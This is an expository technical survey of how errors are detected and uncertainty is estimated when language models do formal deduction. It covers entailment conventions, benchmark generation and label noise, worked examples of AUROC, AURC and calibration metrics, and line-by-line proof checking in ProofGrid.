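# Detecting errors and estimating uncertainty when language models do formal deduction

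## What formal deduction tasks ask, and how an error signal is scored

Deduction is reasoning in which the conclusion must be true if all the premises are true. In a formal deduction task, a language model receives explicit facts and rules and must either work out what follows from them or write a proof or logical formula that another program can check. Researchers like these tasks because a program can compute the right answer and because a model gets little help from what it has memorised about the world.

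Models still make mistakes on formal deduction tasks, and outside a benchmark there is no answer key. Users therefore need an error signal, which is any quantity that they can measure without knowing the right answer and that tends to differ between right and wrong outputs. Candidates include the probability the model assigned to its own words and the agreement between several attempts at the same question.

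### Entailment and the three answers

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation in which the premises are true. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, use the logician's word "interpretation" for such a situation: a way of giving meaning to the names and predicates so that each sentence comes out true or false. Take three premises:

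> Every wumpus is a tumpus. No tumpus is bright. Max is a wumpus.

The vocabulary follows PrOntoQA, a set of test questions from *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022), which uses made-up animals such as wumpuses. Prior knowledge about these animals doesn't exist, so a model can only use the premises to answer.

A statement is true if the premises entail it, false if they entail its negation, and unknown if they entail neither. "Max is bright" is false because the premises entail that Max is a wumpus, therefore a tumpus, and therefore not bright. "Max is cold" is unknown because the premises are consistent both with Max being cold and with Max not being cold.

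The answer "unknown" depends on the open-world assumption, though, under which a statement with no proof either way is unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement without a proof counts as false, just as a traveller can conclude that no train runs at 4 a.m. if a complete timetable lists none. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) has deduction questions in both versions. In the closed-world version, "Max is cold" becomes false and "Max is not cold" becomes true. That version also has no rules with negative conclusions, such as "no tumpus is bright", because "Max is bright" would be false anyway if it had no proof.

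The closed-world assumption can lead to contradictions. If we add the premise "Max is cold or Max is hungry" to the example, neither half has a proof, so both become false, which contradicts the premise. *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) restates the classic result that this cannot happen in Horn databases, where a rule has the form "if A and B, then C" and never concludes "C or D".

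Models often mishandle the convention for reading missing facts. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) contains 320 small scenarios in three versions each, with the same facts, rules and question but a different stated convention. Its labelling program first derives everything that follows from the rules. The label is true if the queried fact is among the results and false if the scenario explicitly denies it. Otherwise, the label is unknown in an open world and false in a closed one. In the third version, a locally closed world, a missing fact is false only if the prompt lists its predicate as complete. For example, if "Max is cold" were missing, it would be false under a prompt that listed "cold" as complete, but unknown under one that listed only "bright".

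In 192 of the scenarios, the right label changes with the convention. Llama 4 Scout answered 71% of all questions correctly but got all three versions right in 18% of those 192 scenarios. For Mistral Medium 3.5, the figures were 96% and 78%. Llama 4 Maverick got all three versions right in 99% of the 192, so unclear wording probably doesn't explain the other models' failures.

Models often wrongly answered "unknown" where the prompt had declared the relevant predicate complete. Belardinelli and colleagues also turned the questions into decisions to approve, deny or request more information. Both DeepSeek V4 models and Mistral Medium requested information in 21% to 23% of the cases where the missing fact already justified a denial. These requests were errors, even though they may look cautious. The rules determine whether "unknown" is correct, so a model can give that answer with high confidence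 and still be wrong.

### Labels, proofs and formulas

The simplest task is to label a statement true, false or unknown. The labels are easy to score, but random guessing will be right a third of the time, or half the time if "unknown" is not an option.

A proof shows the steps that lead to a label. For "Max is bright" it would run: Max is a wumpus; every wumpus is a tumpus; so Max is a tumpus; no tumpus is bright; so Max is not bright. A system can get many more labels right than proofs. Tafjord and colleagues compared their system, ProofWriter, with an earlier one, PRover, on about 2,000 questions that needed five chained inferences. Both gave the right label 99.3% of the time, but PRover's proof was right for only 65.1% of the questions and ProofWriter's for 86.4%, under a strict rule that gave no credit for a nearly correct proof. These are specially trained systems from 2020, so the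 percentages are weak evidence about current models.

The model may instead have to write formulas and leave the deduction to a solver, a program such as Z3 that decides whether formulas can all be true together. The example becomes:

> ∀x (Wumpus(x) → Tumpus(x))
> ∀x (Tumpus(x) → ¬Bright(x))
> Wumpus(Max)

Here ∀x means "for every x", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". Researchers call this translation autoformalization.

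A conclusion is wrong if its label differs from the correct one. A proof step is wrong if it does not follow from the premises or the lines before it. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* gives an example from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The question was whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. The rules lead through several kinds of animal to the dumpuses, which are not hot. InstructGPT correctly derived "Alex is a dumpus", but then followed a different rule, wrote "Numpuses are jompuses", which no premise supports, continued to "Alex is feisty", and wrongly answered "True".

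A translation is wrong if the formula differs in meaning from the sentence. For example, a model might render "No tumpus is bright" as ¬∀x (Tumpus(x) → Bright(x)), which means only that not every tumpus is bright. The solver then returns "unknown" for "Max is bright", which is the wrong answer even though the deduction has no flaw.

Mistakes of this sort can also leave the label correct. A model could translate "every wumpus is a tumpus" as "wumpuses and tumpuses are the same animals" and still get the right answer about both brightness and cold. Arkoudas and Batzoglou similarly object to scoring by final answers because models sometimes reach the right answer through spurious inferences. A signal that predicts wrong labels may therefore miss wrong proofs and wrong formulas, and a reported success rate means little unless we know which kind of error it counts.

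### Uncertainty and error

A model may give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and most of this literature uses "uncertainty" to mean that spread. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, trace it to the input, the model's parameters, the probabilities the model assigns to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the procedure that picks a token from those probabilities. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, add the interpretation of the finished text, and point out that an analyst must decide which outputs count as the same. This decision matters a great deal for formulas, because an analyst who compares only strings would count "Every tumpus is non-bright" and "there is no bright tumpus" as different answers, even though they mean the same thing.

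Spread measures how much a model's outputs vary, not whether any one output is correct under the premises. If the premises imply that "Max is bright" is false, a model that answers "false" six times and "unknown" four times is uncertain but has the right majority answer, while a model that answers "unknown" all ten times is certain but wrong.

That second model has made a confident error. In the extreme form of such an error, the spread is zero. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, identify this case by taking a model's default answer and drawing 15 more with some randomness. They call the error self-consistent when all 16 answers mean the same thing and are wrong. No measure of spread can distinguish such an error from a right answer that the model repeats just as consistently.

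A model's answers can vary even when the premises fix a single correct answer, because the model still has to find it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which was true all along, although mathematicians did not know this until Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995. Ou and colleagues use the usual distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which arises when several different responses are valid, as with a request for a story, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of the model. Uncertainty about the label in a well-posed deduction task is almost entirely epistemic.

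Translation leaves more room for interpretation. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) collected model translations of "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed". The sentence can mean that both groups of students must work hard or that only the physics students must, so two non-equivalent formulas are defensible.

Results can vary between runs even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove random choice. Belardinelli and colleagues found this with their models, and they name nondeterministic low-level code and the batching of requests on servers as causes.

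When a question has only one correct answer, a user who gets different labels from two attempts knows that at least one is wrong. The user could not conclude this from two different stories written from the same prompt. If the labels agree, both could still be wrong.

### Ranking outputs and abstaining

The most direct use of an error signal is selective prediction, which means accepting the outputs with high confidence and sending the rest to a person. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, describe the result with two numbers. Coverage is the share of outputs accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted. Here are ten invented outputs, two of them wrong, sorted by confidence. For signals that measure uncertainty, the order reverses.

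| Rank | Confidence | Output | Error rate if the user accepts down to here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 0 |
| 2 | 0.96 | right | 0 |
| 3 | 0.94 | right | 0 |
| 4 | 0.92 | right | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 0 |
| 6 | 0.88 | right | 0 |
| 7 | 0.72 | wrong | 1/7 = 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.70 | right | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.68 | right | 1/9 = 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.10 | wrong | 2/10 = 0.200 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. To compute it, we pair every wrong output with every right one and find the fraction of pairs in which the wrong output has the higher uncertainty score. Ties count as half a pair, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies, so a useless signal scores 0.5. The table has two wrong outputs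 and eight right ones, which makes 16 pairs. The wrong output at rank 10 has lower confidence than all eight right ones, and the one at rank 7 has lower confidence than the six above it. AUROC is therefore (8 + 6)/16, or 0.875.

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average of the last column. Here it is (0.143 + 0.125 + 0.111 + 0.200) / 10 = 0.058, and lower is better. With two errors in ten, a perfect ranking would put them at ranks 9 and 10 and score 0.031. A random ranking would average 0.2, because a random order leaves the risk at the overall error rate at every coverage, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes. AURC depends on how many outputs are wrong, so a low value may reflect an accurate model more than a good signal.

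The two measures also penalize confident errors differently. If the error at rank 7 moves to rank 1 and the other stays at the bottom, AUROC falls to 8/16, which is chance, and AURC rises to 0.303, which is worse than a random order. AURC rises this much because an error at the top enters the average at every level of coverage, while one at the bottom enters only at full coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC amounts to a reweighted error rate. In this example, the top position has about 29 times the weight of the bottom one.

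Tan and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy detects confident errors, using trivia and science questions rather than deduction. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. Across four models, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 when the wrong answers varied from sample to sample, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Much of that drop follows from the definition, since they selected those errors for their lack of spread. The drop is still a fair measure of how much worse detection is for a user on such errors.

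### Good ranking with bad calibration

AUROC and AURC use only the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. If the scores are well calibrated, about 70% of outputs with a confidence of 0.7 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups outputs into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of outputs.

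With bins of width 0.2, the top six outputs in the table have an average confidence of 0.93 and are all correct, a gap of 0.07. The next three average 0.70 and two of them are correct, a gap of 0.033. The last has confidence 0.10 and is wrong, a gap of 0.10. ECE is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.062.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Here it is 0.076, mostly because of the wrong output with confidence 0.72, whose squared difference is 0.72² = 0.518.

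Halving every confidence does not change the ranking. Another signal might assign 0.8, the overall accuracy, to everything.

| Signal | AUROC | AURC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidences as in the first table | 0.875 | 0.058 | 0.062 | 0.076 |
| Every confidence halved | 0.875 | 0.058 | 0.421 | 0.271 |
| 0.8 for every output | 0.5 | 0.2 (ties broken at random) | 0 | 0.160 |

The halved signal ranks errors as well as before, but its values are badly miscalibrated as probabilities. The constant signal has a perfect ECE even though it cannot distinguish errors from correct outputs. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this loophole. The Brier score is harder to game because it depends on separation as well as calibration. *EpiCaR* (2026) gives the score's standard decomposition into calibration, resolution (how far the signal sorts outputs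 into groups of differing accuracy) and an uncertainty term fixed by the overall accuracy. The constant signal scores zero on the first two, so its Brier score of 0.160 equals the uncertainty term, 0.8 × 0.2.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or AUROC matters more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* considers AUROC less useful for deployment because users want a score they can interpret. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because a model's stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement between a few samples can take only a few values. Luo and colleagues argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for selective prediction. They seem to be right when the goal is to choose which outputs to check, because anyone with some labelled examples can set a threshold on a badly scaled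 score. The scale does matter when there are no such examples, or when a person reads "0.9" and acts on it.

Ganguly and colleagues report a real case of the mismatch. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write solver programs for ProofWriter questions, and scored them by grammar entropy, the average unpredictability of the grammar rules across several sampled programs. AUROC was 0.93 and AURC 0.0008, but ECE was 0.44, about as bad as for the halved signal above. The ranking result may also be unreliable, because the experiment used 100 questions and a single wrong output among roughly 94 to 100 would produce this pair of AUROC and AURC values. An AUROC computed from one error depends only on where that output ranks, so a second error could have changed it substantially.

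## How deduction tasks are generated and labelled

AUROC, AURC and ECE all depend on knowing which outputs were right, so a mistake in the answer key makes the error signal's score inaccurate. For synthetic benchmarks, a program generates both the questions and the key. It generates facts and rules in a logical notation, works out what follows from them, and then translates them into English.

### Building a question step by step

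*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) describes an early program of this kind, which produced RuleTaker, a dataset of true/false questions. For each small world, the program picks a few names and properties from a larger pool, then uses them to generate up to 16 facts and up to nine rules at random. It limits the names and properties because the rules would rarely connect if every sentence used new ones.

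Suppose that such a program has drawn the three earlier premises about Max, along with a new rule and a distractor, which is a sentence that has no bearing on the question:

> Max is a wumpus.
> Every wumpus is a tumpus.
> No tumpus is bright.
> Everything that is not bright is quiet. (new rule)
> Every lempus is bright. (distractor)

The program then does forward chaining. It finds rules whose conditions hold, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. The first round gives "Max is a tumpus", the second "Max is not bright", and the third "Max is quiet". The lempus rule never applies, because nothing in the facts is a lempus. A statement's proof depth is the number of rounds it takes to reach it, so the facts in the text have depth 0.

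The program can now choose queries at whatever depth it needs:

| Query | Label in an open world | Proof depth |
|---|---|---|
| Max is a wumpus | true | 0 |
| Max is a tumpus | true | 1 |
| Max is bright | false | 2 |
| Max is quiet | true | 3 |
| Max is cold | unknown | no proof |

RuleTaker uses the closed-world assumption, which treats unproven statements as false, so it has no "unknown" label. At each depth, the program uses one proven statement as a true question and negates another to make a false one. It then adds an equal number of questions about unproven statements and negates half of them to keep true and false answers balanced. A world with proofs up to depth three yields up to 16 questions. If a random world has no proof deep enough, the program discards it and generates another. Finally, it fills in English templates such as "If someone is … then they are …".

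Deep questions matter because a model can do well on shallow ones without any deduction. Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on questions whose answers were in the text (depth 0). It scored 100% at depth 0 but 11.2% at depth 5, where guessing would give 50%. It had probably learned to treat every unstated fact as false, which is wrong whenever the rules prove the fact. A model trained on questions of depth up to 3 scored 97.6% at depth 5.

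Distractors test whether a model can ignore irrelevant information. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo, 2025) adds one, two or four irrelevant sentences before the premises. These are encyclopedic facts, logical statements such as "All dresses are clothes", or tautologies such as "True is not false". Across seven models, the distractors hurt the performance of methods that translate the text into logic for a solver.

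In an open world, a new premise cannot change a "true" or "false" label, because whatever followed from the old premises still follows. But it can change an "unknown" label to "true" or "false". For example, with the lempus sentence added, "Max is a lempus" should be labelled "false", because all lempuses are bright and Max is not. Forward chaining misses this because it only applies rules from condition to conclusion, so a generator that relied on it would record "unknown".

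In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord and colleagues count a fact as true only if the text states it or it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are true. In one of their worked examples, the lion is not big, and anything that chases the lion is big. It follows that the lion does not chase itself, but their list of the nine valid implications omits this. A model that correctly drew this conclusion would therefore be marked wrong.

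### How the main benchmarks differ

ProofWriter extends RuleTaker with an open-world version and every possible proof of each provable answer. Some questions have over 3,000 proofs, so scoring against a single reference proof would reject many valid ones. ProofGrid, a newer benchmark, uses a program to check the written steps instead. ProofWriter's English is plain, with a vocabulary of about 100 words.

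PrOntoQA uses invented animals, so a model has no facts about them to recall. Hoppe and colleagues describe it as built on chains of modus ponens, the step from "if p then q" and "p" to "q".

*FOLIO*, by Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022), pairs natural language with first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some". In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that people wrote FOLIO's content, drawing on Wikipedia pages. They count 4,351 distinct words in FOLIO but only 76 argument structures, whereas a generator can produce as many structures as needed.

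JustLogic tries to combine varied wording with unlimited structures. Its generator works backwards. To reach "Max is quiet", for instance, it would start from that conclusion and pick an argument form that supports it, perhaps modus ponens from "if Max is not bright, Max is quiet" and "Max is not bright". It would then pick another form to support "Max is not bright", and continue until the argument had the required number of forms, which Chen and colleagues call the proof size. They use seven forms, where ∨ means "or":

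| Form | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | p → q; p | q |
| Modus tollens | p → q; ¬q | ¬p |
| Hypothetical syllogism | p → q; q → r | p → r |
| Disjunctive syllogism | p ∨ q; ¬p | q |
| Reductio ad absurdum | p → q; p → ¬q | ¬p |
| Constructive dilemma | p ∨ q; p → r; q → s | r ∨ s |
| Disjunction elimination | p ∨ q; p → r; q → r | r |

The program then replaces each letter with a sentence from a database of about a million general statements, such as "fertilizers contain phosphorus". A query is labelled "true" if it is the conclusion and "false" if it is the negated conclusion. To make an "uncertain" query, the program picks a different sentence on the same topic.

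The choice of argument forms affects how hard a benchmark is. Among JustLogic questions of equal proof size, accuracy was 10.4 points lower when the argument contained a reductio and 8.0 points lower when it contained a modus tollens, but 5.7 points higher when it contained a modus ponens. A benchmark made of modus ponens chains therefore tests one of the easier kinds of deduction. Proof size also differs from proof depth, because an argument can branch. Only 21 of the 1,000 JustLogic questions with proof size seven need seven steps in a row.

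Chen and colleagues tested how much prior knowledge helps by removing the premises and asking GPT-4 for the label anyway. Random guessing would score 33.3%. GPT-4 scored 40.0% on FOLIO, 37.0% on ProofWriter and 33.7% on JustLogic. Llama 3 70B scored 43.3% on FOLIO and 39.0% on JustLogic. Prior knowledge therefore helped both models less on JustLogic than on the human-written FOLIO, but the difference was not always large.

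On the current version of JustLogic, GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy at 88.8%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 82.0% and DeepSeek R1 at 80.9%. GPT-4o scored 65.6%. The human average was 73.0%, but it comes from 18 people who answered seven questions each, so the comparison is rough at best.

### Labels that a model can guess

Chen and colleagues document a flaw in their JustLogic dataset. The queried statement always appears in the premises when the answer is "true" or "false", but not when it is "uncertain". A simple rule can therefore answer "uncertain" when the statement is missing and otherwise use the negation words to choose between "true" and "false". Without any reasoning, this rule gets 79.6% right when applied to the generator's symbols, which is better than seven of the ten models, and 71.8% when applied to the text alone.

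GPT-5.5 still scored 83.2% on the questions that the rule gets wrong, but DeepSeek R1 fell to 66.2%. The shortcut apparently contributes little to the strongest model's accuracy, though it may contribute a lot to that of some others.

Models also overuse the "uncertain" label. GPT-4o-mini chose it for 67.7% of the questions, although it was correct for about 35%. GPT-5.5 chose it for 43.0%. Calculating from the published accuracies, roughly 22% of GPT-5.5's "uncertain" answers were wrong, compared with about 3% of its "true" and "false" answers. A detector that used only the label and flagged every "uncertain" answer would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.74. Any signal tested on such data should have to beat that figure, because it could match it just by tracking the model's label.

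*ChaosBench-Logic v2* (Thomas, 2026) focuses mainly on this sort of bias. The benchmark has 40,886 true/false questions about 165 dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time according to a rule). Each system has values for 27 properties, and 78 axioms connect the properties. For example, one axiom is that a chaotic system is never periodic.

Llama 3.1 8B answered 60.2% of the questions correctly, compared with the 50.5% it would have got by always answering "false". But it answered "true" only 21.6% of the time, although 49.5% of the statements were true. It classified 88% of the false statements and 32% of the true ones correctly.

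Thomas therefore ranks models by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for random ones and negative for answers that are wrong more often than chance would predict:

> MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the correct "true" and "false" answers, and FP and FN count the incorrect ones. Llama 3.1 8B has an MCC of 0.24, while the best model on the full set, Claude Sonnet 4.6, has 0.60. The larger Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.17 on the 68 questions about when a system changes its behaviour, with 9 correct "true" answers, 17 incorrect ones, 20 correct "false" answers and 22 incorrect ones. With so few questions, the negative score could easily be due to chance.

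The benchmark also includes 4,139 questions that reword others. The average MCC on these was 0.25, compared with 0.32 on simple questions about a single property. Thomas concludes that models have learned the facts but lose them when the wording changes. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because MCC measures whether answers are correct, and a model that gave the same wrong answer to every wording would also score badly. A better test would count how often the answer changes between two wordings of the same question.

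In another experiment, Thomas used contradictions between answers to find errors. A solver changed the fewest answers needed to make each system's properties satisfy all the axioms. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's MCC on single-property questions from 0.22 to 0.33. When Thomas applied the repaired properties to multi-step questions, the model's MCC fell by 0.20, so consistent answers are not necessarily correct.

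Many ChaosBench questions do not state the axioms in the prompt, so they are not formal deduction in the strict sense. The average MCC is 0.52 on questions that supply the premises and 0.05 on questions about changes in behaviour, where the model must already know the relevant numbers.

### When the label itself is wrong

Natural wording can be ambiguous. One FOLIO premise begins "People regularly drink coffee, or they don't want to be addicted to caffeine". It probably means that each person does one or the other, but it could mean that either everyone regularly drinks coffee or nobody wants to be addicted, which is a stronger claim. Whoever writes the formula has to pick a reading, and a model that picks the other one will be wrong according to the answer key.

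Paraphrases cause similar trouble in synthetic data. For one part of RuleTaker, crowdworkers reworded the template sentences, and "Alan is blue" became part of "Alan, who is round and also kind, tends to be rather blue". Someone who tends to be blue might not be blue now. Clark and colleagues admit that another paraphrase, "Charlie has green teeth", does not strictly justify the conclusion that Charlie is green. They like this tolerance for loose phrasing, which is reasonable if the aim is to understand ordinary language but a problem if the labels are meant to show what strictly follows.

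Generating data with a program can also introduce errors. Tafjord and colleagues found that a bug in RuleTaker's checks had allowed a few theories with more than one valid set of answers. This can happen with just two rules, such as "if Bob is not red then Bob is blue" and "if Bob is not blue then Bob is red". Under the closed-world assumption, Bob could be red and not blue, or blue and not red, and the rules don't determine which. Tafjord and colleagues regenerated the data to remove such cases.

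A second, independent program can catch many of these faults. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) compared RuleTaker's semantics with separate solver-based implementations. Chen and colleagues checked all 7,000 JustLogic questions against complete truth tables, and the labels agreed on 6,972, or 99.6%. The premises entailed the intended conclusion every time, so the 28 disagreements are presumably questions labelled "uncertain" whose premises actually settle the statement. Neither kind of check would detect an English sentence that doesn't match its formula.

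Some labels are correct under the benchmark's rules but clash with what people know. In a closed world, "if my car does not have gas then it is not working" proves that the car is not working, because there is no statement that it has gas. Hoppe and colleagues deliberately create such conflicts by negating premises, for example so that men are immortal, which flips the correct answer. These counterfactual premises affected every method they tried, including those that use a solver. Testing models this way is fair when the prompt includes the premises.

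Scoring a model against a benchmark's axioms is less fair when the prompt leaves them out. One ChaosBench axiom is that every conservative system is bounded, but a free particle moving in a straight line conserves its energy and travels arbitrarily far. A model that answers from correct physics may therefore contradict the axiom, and the benchmark would record its answer as a reasoning error.

### What wrong labels do to a detector's score

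Suppose a model answers 10,000 true/false questions and gets 5% of them wrong, while 3% of the labels are also wrong, at random. Of the 500 wrong answers, 485 have a correct label and count as errors. The other 15 match a wrong label and count as right. Of the 9,500 right answers, 285 have a wrong label and count as errors. Scoring against these labels therefore gives 770 errors, 37% of which are right answers.

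A perfect detector gives every wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than every right one, so its true AUROC is 1. Against this key, it still ranks the 485 real errors at the top, but it scores the 285 right answers that the key marks wrong like any other right answer. Those 285 therefore score higher in only about half of their comparisons with answers marked right, and the measured AUROC is about 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.5, or 0.81.

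For a detector with true AUROC A, the measured value is 0.5 + (r − h)(A − 0.5). Here r is the share of apparent errors that are real, and h is the share of apparently right answers that are really wrong. In this example, r is 0.630 and h is 0.002. Other error rates give different results:

| Model's true error rate | Wrong labels | Apparent errors that are real | Measured AUROC, perfect detector | Measured AUROC, true value 0.90 |
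|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 89% | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 3% | 63% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 3% | 25% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.4% | 93% | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The same 3% of wrong labels distorts the evaluation of an error detector far more when the model being checked is accurate. If the model errs on 1% of the questions, three quarters of its apparent errors come from wrong labels, and an excellent detector looks barely useful. Saturation, the point at which models answer almost everything correctly, is therefore a problem for research on error detection as well as for ranking models.

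AURC worsens even more. For the perfect detector and the model with a 5% error rate, it rises from about 0.0013 to 0.031, because 3% of the answers the detector accepts will still count as wrong, however carefully it chooses them.

Harder questions would help because they produce more real errors. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* builds difficult RuleTaker problems from random logic puzzles that are hard for solvers. Chen and colleagues instead made the arguments longer, and DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell to 65% at proof sizes from eight to eleven.

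The calculation assumes that the wrong labels are random, but they probably cluster on ambiguous questions, where the model may also be unsure. That can make a detector look better than it is. If the detector gave its highest score to all 500 wrong answers and to the 285 right answers with wrong labels, its true AUROC would be 0.985. The measured value would be 0.999, because the answer key would count those 285 right answers as errors.

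A researcher can correct most of the wrong labels by rechecking only the questions where the model and the answer key disagree. In the example, this takes 770 checks instead of 10,000 and finds 285 of the 300 wrong labels.

Checking the labels matters most in small experiments. Ganguly and colleagues scored their error signals against the benchmarks' own labels. A program generates ProofWriter's labels, and probably less than 3% of them are wrong. But o3-mini made so few real errors on ProofWriter that even one wrong label could change the AUROC substantially.

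## How written proofs are checked and the first wrong step is found

Since a right label can hide an invalid proof, someone has to check the steps themselves. Suppose a model has the three premises about Max and the distractor "every lempus is bright", and must decide whether Max is bright. It writes:

> Max is a wumpus, so Max is a tumpus. Every lempus is bright, so Max is bright. No tumpus is bright, so Max is not bright. The answer is "false".

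The answer is correct, but the second sentence does not follow, because no premise makes Max a lempus. A proof checker, a program that tests each step against fixed rules, would have caught the bad step if the model had written the argument in formal notation.

A checker needs the premises and the proof but no answer key, so it can detect errors when the correct answer is unknown. For the steps of a formal proof, its verdict is much more reliable than any statistic about the model's outputs. But it takes the formal premises as given, and it can't process ordinary prose.

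### Checking a proof line by line

In natural deduction, each line of a proof is an assumption or follows from earlier lines by a named rule. Arkoudas and Batzoglou designed a small language of this kind, called NDL, which has 24 inference rules and fits in a short prompt. NDL has no word for "every", so the premises have to be about Max alone. If W, T, B and L stand for "Max is a wumpus", "a tumpus", "bright" and "a lempus", a correct proof is:

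```
assert premise-1 := (W ==> T)
assert premise-2 := (T ==> ~B)
assert premise-3 := W
assert premise-4 := (L ==> B)
# Goal: ~B

1  T BY mp on premise-1, premise-3;
2  (~B) BY mp on premise-2, T
```

Here `~` means "not" and `mp` is modus ponens. The checker keeps a list of the formulas that currently hold, called the assumption base, which starts with only the premises. On line 1, it confirms that both formulas after `on` are in the base, applies the rule, and compares the result with the formula before `BY`. They match, so it adds T to the base, where line 2 can use it. The last conclusion is the goal, so the checker accepts the proof.

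A proof can also make a temporary assumption. For example, `assume L { B BY mp on premise-4, L }` supposes that Max is a lempus and derives that he is bright. At the closing brace, the checker removes L and B from the base and adds only the conditional (L ==> B). A later line that used B by itself would be wrong.

Here is the proof with the bad step from the opening example:

```
1  T BY mp on premise-1, premise-3;
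2  B BY mp on premise-4, L;
3  (~B) BY mp on premise-2, T
```

The checker stops at line 2 and reports that L is not in the assumption base. Line 3 would pass if checked alone, and it reaches the goal, but the proof is invalid.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou sort such errors into three types:

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The text does not fit the grammar | `T INFERRED BY mp on premise-1, premise-3` |
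| Type | A rule has the wrong number or form of arguments | `W BY left-and on premise-1`, which tries to take the left half of an "and" from an "if … then" |
| Logic | A rule uses a formula that does not hold, or yields a different conclusion from the one stated | `B BY mp on premise-4, L` |

### ProofGrid's tasks

Arkoudas and Batzoglou built the ProofGrid benchmark suite, most of which uses NDL or an even simpler version of it. The problems use letters instead of words. They tested 24 models released from late 2024 onwards, including GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

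| Kind of task | What the model must do | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Proof writing | Derive the goal from the premises | 5 |
| Proof checking | Accept a proof or report its first error | 3 |
| Proof masking | Restore hidden formulas and rule names | 2 |
| Gap-filling | Supply missing pieces of a proof | 2 |
| Equational reasoning | Work with equations, including checking and gap-filling | 3 |

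In a masking task, line 1 of the example might become `MASK1 BY MASK2 on premise-1, premise-3`, and the model would have to answer T and `mp`. Because more than one answer may work, a program puts the model's answers into the proof and runs the checker on all of it. Gap-filling tasks remove entire subproofs, so the model has to work out what the missing part was for.

A proof is restored only if every mask is filled correctly, so a model that fills each mask correctly 99% of the time would restore a proof with 60 masks only 55% of the time, compared with 94% at 99.9% accuracy per mask. Gemini 3.1 Pro restored 98% of short proofs, which had a median of 25 lines, and GPT-4o restored 5%. On 50 proofs of 323 to 946 lines, the best model, GPT-5.4, restored only 38%, although these proofs had fewer completely hidden steps.

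Gap-filling also became much harder with long proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of the short proofs but none of the 50 long ones, and it returned nothing meaningful for about half of those. GPT-5.4 completed 51%. Even short gaps can be harder than writing a proof from scratch, because the model must follow someone else's plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% on the simplest writing task and 75% on gap-filling.

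### Separating slips from failures of reasoning

A strict checker rejects many proofs whose reasoning is sound. In NDL, `p & q & r` means `p & (q & r)`, so its left half is `p`. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned one proof correctly but took `p & q` as the left half, and the checker rejected the proof at that line.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built an instrumented checker that repairs such slips. It first fixes what syntax it can, for example by adding missing braces and semicolons or replacing square brackets with parentheses. It then evaluates the proof step by step, ignoring double negations, the order of the two halves of an "and", and confusion between the left and right versions of a rule. It stops at the first substantive failure, such as a conclusion that does not follow or an attempt to split an "or" as if it were an "and".

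The simplest writing task has 400 problems, typically with only three different letters. The slips in the table are those that the checker repaired:

| Model | Accuracy, strict | Accuracy, instrumented | Slips per proof | Share of slips that were syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 0.1 | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% | 0.2 | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 0.2 | 90% |
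| GPT-5 | 62% | 92% | 0.9 | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% | 1.2 | 38% |
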